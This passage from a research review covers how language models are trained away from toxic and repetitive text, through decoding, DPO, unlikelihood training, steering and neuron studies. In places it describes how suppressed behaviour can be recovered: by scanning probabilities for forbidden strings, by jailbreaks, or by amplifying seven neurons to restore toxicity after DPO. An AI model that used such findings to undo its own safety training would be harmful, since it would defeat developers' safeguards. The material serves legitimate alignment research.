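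He used passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from 26 possibilities, so that a model could know them only from training. He used DPO to train Pythia-160M, a small research model, to prefer random passwords to a fixed set of forbidden ones when they followed the word "regular". He then taught the model to write most of the forbidden passwords after the word "reverse". He never trained it to write the rest, usually 5 per cent of the set.

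After "reverse", the model gave the tokens of these held-out passwords a probability of about 4.3 per cent, which is 13 per cent above the 3.8 per cent expected by chance. The effect appeared consistently over eight runs. It is tiny in practical terms, because the probability of a whole password is still less than one in 10²¹, although that is about seven times the probability of a random guess.

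The conditions were also highly artificial. The effect appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when Roger froze half of the network during part of the training, used the two prefixes and kept the held-out share below a quarter. The 13 per cent was a brief peak. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write something from penalties alone, but not that ordinary training has this effect.

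The danger is greatest for secrets that a model could learn only from the negative examples, such as a leaked password or an unpublished security flaw. Someone who can read the model's probabilities might find a forbidden string by looking for unusually improbable tokens. The danger is smaller for insults, because a model trained on web text has already learned them. Roger makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an assistant to produce what its developers trained it not to. He thinks they mostly recover abilities the model had before safety training, rather than what it learned from the penalties.

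Roger sees a more ordinary risk in methods like Quark, which train a model to imitate bad text after a label. If the model doesn't rely on the label enough, it could also write some of what it learned after "worst" when given "best". Quark's results show no sign of this, since toxicity fell steadily after all five labels during training. Lu and colleagues also suggest deleting the labels for the toxic groups before releasing a model, so that users can't ask for the worst one.

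## Experiments on repetition

Changing how a model picks its next token can remove most repetition without any training. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) adapted the smallest GPT-2 to Wikipedia articles and found that 69 per cent of the token pairs in its greedy output were repeats. With nucleus sampling, the figure fell to 4.5 per cent, close to the 3.9 per cent in human text. No decoding setting reduces toxicity as much. Repetitive loops have returned, however, in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering.

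### How often likely text loops

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Passages stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
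| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Beam search loops less as it tracks more candidates, but largely because its texts get shorter.

The perplexity column shows how far the most probable text is from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps departing from the most predictable word. They doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem. *Repetition In Repetition Out* later tested this on Meta's OPT models. Repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but further increases in size helped less, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated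 itself heavily.

### How a loop strengthens itself

Text can be predictable and dull without repeating itself. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) investigated why models repeat themselves by copying a sentence up to 100 times into a model's context and measuring the probability of each token in the next copy. After a single copy, more than 90 per cent of the tokens were more probable than the first time. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off.

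The same thing happened with strings of random words, so the model seems to have learned to copy whatever text came just before, whether or not it makes sense. With repetition, probability rose faster for sentences that were already probable, which are the kind greedy decoding produces. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia collection that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.02 per cent of sentences repeated the one before.

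Sampling usually escapes repetition loops, but it works best before a loop has taken hold. Suppose every token of a ten-token sentence has a 90 per cent chance of continuing the copy. Greedy decoding copies the sentence forever, while sampling completes one copy 35 per cent of the time and five in a row only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the chance per token has already risen to 99 per cent, sampling completes five more copies 61 per cent of the time.

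### A model that remembers one word

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, analyze repetition formally using a much simpler model, which chooses each word based only on the previous word. Under greedy decoding, every word then has one fixed successor. The vocabulary is finite, so unless the text ends, it must eventually reuse a word, and from there it repeats exactly. If "the" leads to "south", "south" to "crater", "crater" to "of" and "of" back to "the", the model repeats those four words indefinitely.

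With sampling, a text can return to "the" and leave by another route. Fu and colleagues measure the tendency to go round the same loop twice as:

R = tr(B²)/(ζn) + tr(B⁴)/(ζn)² + tr(B⁶)/(ζn)³ + …

B gives the probability of moving from each word to each other word, and the trace, tr, adds up the probabilities of returning to the starting word. ζn is the average number of possible next words. Greedy decoding reduces ζn to 1, so the sum's terms need not shrink and it can be infinite.

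The theory also implies that nucleus sampling reduces loops because it is random, not because it discards improbable tokens. Discarding them should make repetition slightly worse. This is consistent with the figures from Holtzman and colleagues, in which unrestricted sampling looped least and sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens looped more.

Xu and colleagues object that real models use much more context than the previous word. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models that differ from the simple one by small random amounts, but self-reinforcement isn't random, because it always makes another copy more likely. The theory therefore explains how greedy decoding can enter a loop better than it explains why the loop becomes harder to leave with each repetition.

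Their account also predicts that the words causing repetition will be "high-inflow" words, which many other words lead to with high probability. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested this by repeatedly feeding models their own last two tokens and recording where they ended up. The usual end points did have high inflow, but so do common words. Compared with 50 equally common tokens, the end point stood out for its inflow in only one of 13 models.

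### Decoding, objective or data

A language model's probabilities already favor copying, and greedy decoding turns this preference into an endless loop. *Repetition In Repetition Out* traces the preference to the training data. The researchers sorted the passages in five text collections by how repetitive they were, split each collection into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 on each part. More repetitive training text led to more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

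They then trained models on complete collections but often hid the earlier copies of repeated phrases, so the models had to predict the next word without them. On Wikipedia text, this "repetition dropout" cut repeated pairs under greedy decoding from 47 to 10 per cent. Hiding the same number of random tokens cut them only to 38 per cent. All the models used the ordinary likelihood objective, which counts against the view that likelihood training inevitably produces loops.

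The remedy raised perplexity on human text from 22.0 to 28.3, because earlier mentions often help predict later words, as when an article about a general repeats the general's name. When the researchers hid earlier mentions from a normally trained model, it became noticeably worse at predicting words tied to the article's subject, but not at predicting repeated grammatical words. Training therefore rewards copying, which greedy decoding then overuses.

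Hiding earlier copies also keeps the network from practising how to copy, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the network. The paper's re-test of ScaleGrad, a training method that favours words not yet used in the text, doesn't either. ScaleGrad cut repeated word pairs from 47 to 12 per cent when it treated all earlier words as used, and to 18 per cent when it treated only the repeated ones as used. But treating an equally large random selection of earlier words as used still cut repeated pairs to 23 per cent, so penalizing repeats can't explain all of the benefit.

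Other evidence is mixed on whether training data explains repetition. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023), models trained on text with repeated patterns fell into loops, while a model trained on text without them showed no such preference. Vera Zúñiga compared models of similar size trained on the same dataset, the Pile. Given random two-token prompts, Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever 43 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-Neo-125M. Something other than data and size must account for that gap, though a test with two tokens of context may be a poor guide to ordinary writing.

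These explanations are more compatible than their authors' disagreements suggest. Human text repeats itself enough that copying helps predict it, likelihood training teaches the model to copy, and greedy decoding always selects the copied text. The training objective seems the least plausible as a sole cause, because the same objective with altered data produced far fewer loops.

The data also seem to explain why instruction-tuned assistants loop less than older models. Training Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered its share of repeated pairs from 48 to 15 per cent. Training it on instructions built from Wikipedia text raised the share to 54 per cent.

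### Penalties during generation

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that the text already contains. Keskar and colleagues introduced a common version with CTRL, which divides each such score by a constant, θ, before the softmax. Suppose a model is describing the Moon and has already used "crater", but not "rim" or "valley". With invented scores and θ = 1.2, the penalty has this effect:

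| Next word | Score | Probability | Score with penalty | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crater | 6.0 | 57% | 5.0 | 33% |
| rim | 5.5 | 35% | 5.5 | 55% |
| valley | 4.0 | 8% | 4.0 | 12% |

Greedy decoding now chooses "rim". If the model were already repeating itself heavily and "crater" had a score of 12, the penalty would lower the score to 10, and "crater" would still have a probability of 99 per cent. A larger θ would break that loop but would also suppress words that need to be repeated, such as "the" or a person's name. Dividing a negative score by θ would raise it, so software usually multiplies negative scores by θ instead.

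Blocking is stricter because it forbids any sequence of a set length, such as three tokens, that has already appeared. Arora and colleagues found that a model with this restriction tended to repeat itself in slightly different words.

### Training a model not to copy

The method of Xu and colleagues, DITTO, trains on artificial loops. It takes a real sentence, repeats it until it fills the model's context, and teaches the model to give each token a lower probability in every new copy:

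loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ × pₙ₋₁|)

Here pₙ is the token's probability in the nth copy, and λ is 0.5 for open-ended text. If a token has a probability of 0.6 in one copy, a probability of 0.3 in the next gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.92. Half of the training uses ordinary text, so the model can still learn when to repeat a name.

Under greedy decoding, DITTO reduced the share of repeated four-token runs from 44 to 22 per cent. The strongest form of unlikelihood training cut it to 8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in human text. But DITTO's text was closer to human writing on MAUVE, scoring 0.77 against 0.48, and raters preferred it in 65 per cent of comparisons. Xu and colleagues report that the unlikelihood model often strayed from the prompt. *Repetition In Repetition Out* re-ran DITTO and found a smaller drop in repeated four-token runs, from 33 to 28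 per cent, so its benefit may depend on the model and set-up.

With nucleus sampling, the ordinary model repeated 1.4 per cent of four-token runs, close to the human rate of 1.1 per cent, so there was little excess repetition left to fix. Unlikelihood training overcorrected, lowering the rate to 0.08 per cent, far below the human rate.

Su and colleagues blame the model's internal representations. In GPT-2, the vectors for different tokens in a sentence had cosine similarities above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Their training method, SimCTG, adds a contrastive loss for each pair of tokens:

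loss = max(0, ρ − 1 + similarity)

With ρ at 0.5, for example, the loss pushes two vectors apart until their similarity is 0.5 or less. A matching decoding method, contrastive search, then picks the candidate with the highest value of:

(1 − α) × probability − α × highest similarity to any earlier token

Suppose α is 0.6, and "crater" has a probability of 0.8 and "rim" 0.1. If their highest similarities to earlier tokens are 0.95 and 0.40, "crater" scores −0.25 and "rim" −0.20, so the search picks "rim". In a model where nearly all tokens are similar, those similarities might be 0.99 and 0.95. "Crater" would then score −0.27 and "rim" −0.53, so the search would pick "crater" and the loop would continue.

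The experiment supported this. Contrastive search left 44 per cent of pairs repeated in the ordinary model but only 3.9 per cent in the SimCTG model, the same as in human text. Raters also found the SimCTG text more fluent than nucleus samples from the ordinary model. But *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su, 2022) later found the similarity problem only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2, and contrastive search worked on other models without extra training. High similarity therefore can't be the general cause of loops, even if reducing it helped GPT-2.

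### The shared comparison

Lu and colleagues compared several training methods using the smallest GPT-2 model and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with greedy decoding for every method. They took the first, second and fourth rows of the results below from Su and colleagues and added human ratings.

| Training method | Repeated token pairs | MAUVE | Perplexity on human text | Overall human rating |
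|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 0.03 | 24.2 | 1.96 |
| SimCTG | 67% | 0.05 | 23.8 | 2.08 |
| Quark | 40% | 0.74 | 26.2 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24% | 0.69 | 28.6 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 19% | 0.82 | 28.0 | 3.87 |

SimCTG looks almost useless in the table because the results leave out contrastive search, the decoding method designed for it. All the methods remain far above the human repetition rate of 3.9 per cent. Ordinary GPT-2 nearly reaches that rate with nucleus sampling.

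Quark, the reward method that did well against toxicity, repeated more than the unlikelihood model. Lu and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the unlikelihood loss directly lowers the probability of specific tokens, whereas Quark gives one score to a whole text. Arora and colleagues suggest another reason: Quark still learns by imitation, which makes it hard to penalize particular sequences. Greedy decoding probably adds to the problem. Imitating varied texts spreads probability over many good continuations, but the repeated phrase can remain the most probable one, and greedy decoding will choose it.

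Unlikelihood, the direct loss, raised perplexity on human text by 18 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for Quark, presumably because people reuse many of the words that unlikelihood penalizes. Quark alone also scored slightly higher on MAUVE than unlikelihood alone. Combining the two gave the least repetition and by far the best ratings, and it raised perplexity slightly less than unlikelihood alone.

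Director, the model with a built-in classifier for unwanted tokens, also performed almost as well as unlikelihood training. Arora and colleagues used a program to label repeated sequences of tokens, trained the classifier on those labels and had GPT-2 Medium write the next sentence of a text by greedy decoding. They counted the token pairs that had already appeared in the output or the prompt.

| Method | Repeated pairs per text | Average length | Repeated pairs per 100 tokens |
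|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 17.8 | 51 | 35 |
| Unlikelihood on single tokens | 7.1 | 37 | 19 |
| Director | 3.8 | 30 | 13 |
| Unlikelihood on generated sequences | 3.1 | 30 | 10 |
| Blocking repeated three-token runs | 3.7 | 44 | 8 |

The last column corrects for length. The simple block did best on that measure without any training, although a count can't detect ideas repeated in different words. Word overlap with human text was about the same for all five.

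### Why toxicity is harder to remove

A short program can label repeated tokens, so Lu and colleagues could add a direct loss to the reward when training against repetition. For toxicity, they had only the reward, because a classifier's score for a finished text doesn't show how to adjust each token.

The results also fit the theoretical prediction that negative examples work better against repeated words, which are usually probable, than against toxic ones, which usually aren't. Unlikelihood training removed about two thirds of the repeated pairs in GPT-2's output, but in Zheng and colleagues' dialogue experiment it did no better against toxicity than training on safe replies alone. The two experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

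Sampling can help a model escape a repetitive loop, but drawing 25 samples also gives it 25 chances to write something toxic. With nearly greedy decoding, GPT-2 Large still wrote toxic text for most of the "challenging" prompts, probably because the most likely continuation of an abusive prompt is often abusive.

Suppressing an attribute seems easiest when a program can locate the fault in particular tokens, the model gives those tokens a high probability, and good alternatives are nearly as probable. An overused phrase is unwanted but meets all three conditions, so being unwanted is not what makes an attribute hard to suppress. A politely worded stereotype does not reliably meet any of the conditions.

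### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition is harder to remove when a model has no good alternative. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and allowed up to 30,000 tokens per answer. They counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

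Every reasoning model tested looped under greedy decoding. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, while QwQ-32B, whose reasoning it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. Hard problems caused more loops than easy ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51 per cent of its answers to hard problems and 13 per cent of its answers to easy ones. Ordinary instruction-tuned versions of some of the same models hardly looped at all.

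The student loops much more often than its teacher, which would not happen if it had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly. Pipis and colleagues therefore suspect errors in learning, and built a small puzzle to show how these could cause loops. A model must find its way from a starting point to a goal, with five paths leading from a junction. In the training examples, the walker takes the right path with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3.

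A model that can't identify the right path splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3, so it is the most probable move and greedy decoding always chooses it. A small transformer trained on the puzzle behaved much like this. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal only 5 per cent of the time, although picking a path at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time. In a mathematical problem, the equivalent of going back might be restating a known fact when the next step of the proof is too hard to find.

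Self-reinforcement also makes repetition worse. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the model's probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes loops as a self-reinforcing failure during generation, and intervenes in the model's cache, the stored record of earlier tokens.

The usual remedy for looping is a higher temperature. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend settings between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, a higher temperature removed most looping, but smaller models still wrote longer answers than larger ones. In a version of the puzzle whose training examples also explored wrong paths, the model escaped the loop at a temperature of 1 but still hadn't learned the way, and needed 67 steps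 on average, against 25 for a perfect learner. The researchers switched off repetition penalties, so they didn't test whether those would help.

Changing the training examples worked better in another version of the puzzle, where the model had to try paths until it found the goal. The model kept returning to the same one or two paths and succeeded 44 per cent of the time under greedy decoding. After training on examples that slightly favoured untried paths, it never revisited a path and always succeeded. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a full-sized reasoning model, where a revisited path is harder to recognize. For example, in one answer that Pipis and colleagues examined, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept re-deriving the same fact about a word puzzle well before it began to repeat a sentence exactly.

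## What happens inside the model

Training can lower a model's toxicity score without removing what the model learned from toxic text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that preference training left GPT-2's toxic components in place. They restored the toxic behaviour by amplifying seven of them. A later study also found that larger models keep the ability to produce toxic text, but it traced the suppression to small changes across the whole network. Repetition is a different problem because some of the components that contribute to repetitive loops also help a model learn from examples.

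### Toxic directions in GPT-2

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, k, which determines when it fires, and a value vector, v, which it adds to the stream:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

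Here x is the residual stream, and kᵢ · x measures how well it matches the neuron's key. The function σ leaves large positive matches almost unchanged and turns clearly negative ones into values near zero.

Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers, on about 560,000 comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94 per cent of unseen comments correctly. The probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream, and the researchers looked for neurons whose value vectors point nearly the same way. One such neuron made swear words more likely, and another promoted words like "delusional" and "arrogant".

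A probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test whether these directions affect toxicity, Lee and colleagues subtracted them from the last layer while GPT-2 continued the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's value vector lowered it to 0.305. In both cases, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

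### What preference training changed

Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap in probability between preferred and rejected texts. It compares both probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages large changes.

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. Unmodified GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations, and PPLM, steering towards toxicity, generated the rejected ones. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Each part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

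After training, the toxic neurons fired less because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, away from those neurons' keys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a toxic neuron's match with the stream is 3 before training, so it fires at about 3. If training lowers the match to 0.3, the neuron fires at about 0.2 and adds little. Multiplying its key by ten brings the match back to 3.

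The researchers did this to seven of the model's roughly 98,000 neurons. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above the original 0.453, while perplexity stayed at 23.3. This is strong evidence that DPO had left the ability to write toxic text intact, which is possible in theory whenever training lowers a probability without bringing it to zero. It is weaker evidence that DPO worked mainly by reducing the activation of those seven neurons, because amplifying them might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic. Scaling the same keys in the original model would be a useful control.

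### A few neurons or half the network

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested on four models whether DPO works by reducing the activation of toxic neurons. They ran each original model with selected neurons set to their average activations after DPO, a technique called activation patching. If this explanation is right, patching only the toxic neurons should reproduce most of DPO's effect.

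| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after patching the 256 most toxic neurons | Share of DPO's effect from those 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Yang and colleagues took every neuron whose shift reduced toxicity and sorted these neurons into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

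The four groups together contain more than half of each model's neurons, which makes that result less surprising. The remaining neurons shifted towards toxicity during DPO, and the patching left those shifts out. The experiment therefore shows how widely DPO spreads its changes, but it doesn't identify a special set of neurons.

The two papers mostly agree. Both found that DPO spread its changes over many neurons, but Lee and colleagues thought these changes worked by keeping a few toxic neurons from activating. That explanation fits GPT-2 Medium, the model they studied, better than the newer models. Both papers hold that the harmful abilities remain, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a small disruption almost anywhere in the network could bring them back.

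Both groups suspect that the weights moved so little because DPO keeps the model close to its original version. If so, adding an attribute with DPO might be as easy to undo as suppressing one, but neither paper tests this.

### Toxic training data and later steering

If later training doesn't erase toxicity, a developer could try to make it easier to isolate. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, plus posts from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5.

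A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Their hypothesis is that if toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with those for useful features, and subtracting it would damage those features too. In a tiny transformer with four dimensions and twelve features, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as the researchers added examples of it. In OLMo, probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average when 4chan text made up 25 per cent of the training data.

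Li and colleagues then shifted the outputs of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during generation. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 31.2 | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 24.8 | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 20.4 | 28.3 | 2.72 |
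| C4 only | Strong | 13.3 | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 46.1 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 20.1 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 14.3 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 7.1 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was much more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the C4 model with medium steering, and it predicted text better. When both models had a loss of just under 2.9, however, they scored about the same on those prompts, and the 4chan model was clearly less toxic only on ToxiGen. Its lowest toxicity scores came at a loss of 3.23, a perplexity of 25, compared with about 13 for the unsteered C4 model.

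Steering worked best with ten per cent 4chan text. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered C4 model.

The toxic data also helped DPO, lowering the model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 29.7 to 13.0 with almost no change in loss. Fine-tuning on good answers improved much less, from 28.0 to 25.8. This fits the earlier evidence that suppression benefits from examples of what to avoid, since DPO trains the model away from rejected answers and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use them.

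Filtering toxic text out of the training data gives a less toxic model from the start, but Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study led by Shayne Longpre in which filtering also made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions. Adding toxic text makes sense only if the developer will detoxify the model afterwards, and anyone who can turn off the steering gets the more toxic model back. Labelled pretraining also keeps toxic text in the data, but it teaches the model to separate that text from the rest.

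### Editing activations and weights

Repeated steering can cause the other failure, repetition, by moving a model's internal state outside its normal range, which also raises perplexity (*A Coin Flip Per Token*, 2026). In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma 2 2B by steering it away from toxicity while it answered a standard set of instructions.

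| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repeated three-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 1% |
| All | 41.2 | 9% |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.2 | 4% |
| Half, chosen by a controller | 23.9 | 1% |

Repetition rose even though every version used a repetition penalty. The controller tracks how far the recent text has drifted from the desired behaviour and steers more often when the drift persists. At the same number of steered tokens, it reduced toxicity more than steering randomly chosen tokens did. Much of the damage from steering therefore seems to come from applying it when the model doesn't need it.

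*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also chooses which numbers in the internal state to change. It first rules out those that don't differ reliably between toxic and non-toxic text. At each token, it then changes a remaining number only if its current value is more typical of toxic text. Suppose a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with the same spread in both. GAPS would change a value of 1.6 but leave 0.3 alone.

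Without steering, 6.52 per cent of Gemma-3 4B's continuations were toxic. DSAS, an existing method that steers harder when the context looks toxic, lowered this to 3.52 per cent. Adding GAPS lowered it to 0.48 per cent, a 93 per cent reduction from the unsteered rate. Fereidouni and colleagues limited how much DSAS, with or without GAPS, could harm the model's text prediction and general knowledge. At a rate of 0.48 per cent, if every prompt were equally risky, 11 per cent of prompts would still produce at least one toxic continuation in 25.

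Yang and colleagues used their analysis of DPO to design a simpler edit. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, so that neurons pushing towards toxicity contributed less and those pushing away from it contributed more. In Llama-3.1-8B, this matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241. Perplexity stayed near the original 7.0, while DPO had raised it to 14.7. However, the edited model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the real ones. The overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.196, whereas DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

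An edit to the weights needs no extra work during generation. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called ProFS, which compares the model's internal states on toxic and non-toxic texts and finds the main directions, V, that separate them. It then removes those directions from what selected MLP layers can write:

edited W = (I − VVᵀ) × W

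If toxicity were the first of two dimensions, a neuron that added (3, 2) to the residual stream before ProFS would add (0, 2) after it. ProFS comes closer than DPO to removing the model's ability to produce toxic text, although the layers it doesn't edit can still add vectors in the toxic directions.

Such edits also remove anything useful that shares those directions. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), researchers trained a copy of Llama-2-7B on toxic text and took the difference between its weights and the original's. Subtracting the whole difference from the original didn't reduce toxicity effectively without harming other tasks, because part of it overlapped with ordinary skills. They identified the shared part using seven models trained on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting only the rest reduced toxicity and preserved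 accuracy on the other tasks.

### Copying heads and repetition neurons

Repetition more clearly shares components with a useful skill. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that complete a pattern already present in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat on the mat" more likely. These heads help models learn a task from examples in the prompt, but a repetitive loop also consists of copying earlier text.

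Induction heads may also connect two rival explanations of repetition, one based on training data and the other on the network. Vera Zúñiga cites research showing that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether these heads form.

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for individual neurons that cause repetition loops in four models with between 1.8 and 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's activation in the 30 tokens before a loop began with its activation in the 30 tokens after, and selected the neurons whose activation rose most. Switching these neurons off at the start of a loop reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, and did little harm to perplexity.

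Turning the neurons up in normal text caused loops. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence about stainless steel sinks and then began copying what it had written before the intervention. Turning up random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so part of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30 per cent of the repetition to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained.

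In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) then measured what else such changes damage, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to classify another sequence. One task was to distinguish sequences with a repeating pattern, such as "XHXH", from random ones, such as "ZEWF".

| Components switched off | Fall in the share of patterns recognized, across five tasks |
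|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in middle layers | 2 to 7 points |
| 250 repetition neurons in late layers | 38 to 68 points |
| 31 induction heads | 53 to 77 points |

Switching off the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40 per cent, but it also made translations worse. Without examples in the prompt, BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a 100-point scale, fell by 6 to 12 points. Switching off the middle neurons also reduced repetition, and lowered BLEU by less than one point. Doan and colleagues therefore recommend the middle layers as the safer target.

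Induction heads were harder to use to control repetition. Switching off the top 3 per cent sharply reduced it, but some of it returned when more were switched off, and switching off random heads also had some effect.

Repetition may be hard to suppress partly because loops don't all have the same cause. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared loops that Pythia models fell into after ordinary sentences with identical loops prompted by showing the models the repeated text twice. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, some attention heads contributed to both kinds, but one head was strongly active only in the ordinary loops and another only in the prompted ones. The model was also more confident at the start of the ordinary loops. Disabling the heads behind one kind of loop could therefore leave much of the other kind in place.

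### From small models to the largest ones

In experiments like these, researchers can identify which components of a small open model contribute to toxicity or repetition by changing them and measuring the result. The models here have at most 8 billion parameters, and the findings vary even within that range. The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium but only 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Size can't be the only reason for the difference, since the figure is 16 per cent in Mistral-7B and 2 per cent in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

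Repetition also varies between models. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found that activating repetition-related features caused more repetition in GPT-2 Small than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. Vera Zúñiga points out that studies that train their own models to test the effect of data are further limited because they cover few models and usually a single training recipe. Li and colleagues, for example, found their best share of toxic data using one 1-billion-parameter design and one forum, and they advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

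Outside researchers can't run these tests on the largest commercial models, because patching or editing a model requires access to its internal activations or weights. So the published experiments don't establish that those models bypass toxicity, or fall into loops, in the same way as the models tested.

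## What human ratings and audits say about the scores

Human raters agree with the automatic scores that detoxified models write less toxic text on average. But they often disagree with the scores on text that is still rated toxic after strong detoxification, much of which is harmless. The scores also change when Jigsaw updates Perspective, the classifier that produces most of them, so two methods' scores are comparable only if they were computed at about the same time.

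### Three methods and their combinations

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They compared three ways of making it less toxic:

- The training filter removes every document that Perspective scores above a threshold, and a new model trains from scratch on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents.
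- The output filter has the model write up to four continuations and returns the first one that a separate classifier scores below 0.01. If none does, it returns the lowest-scoring one.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it writes.

The table gives the toxicity probability for 25 continuations.

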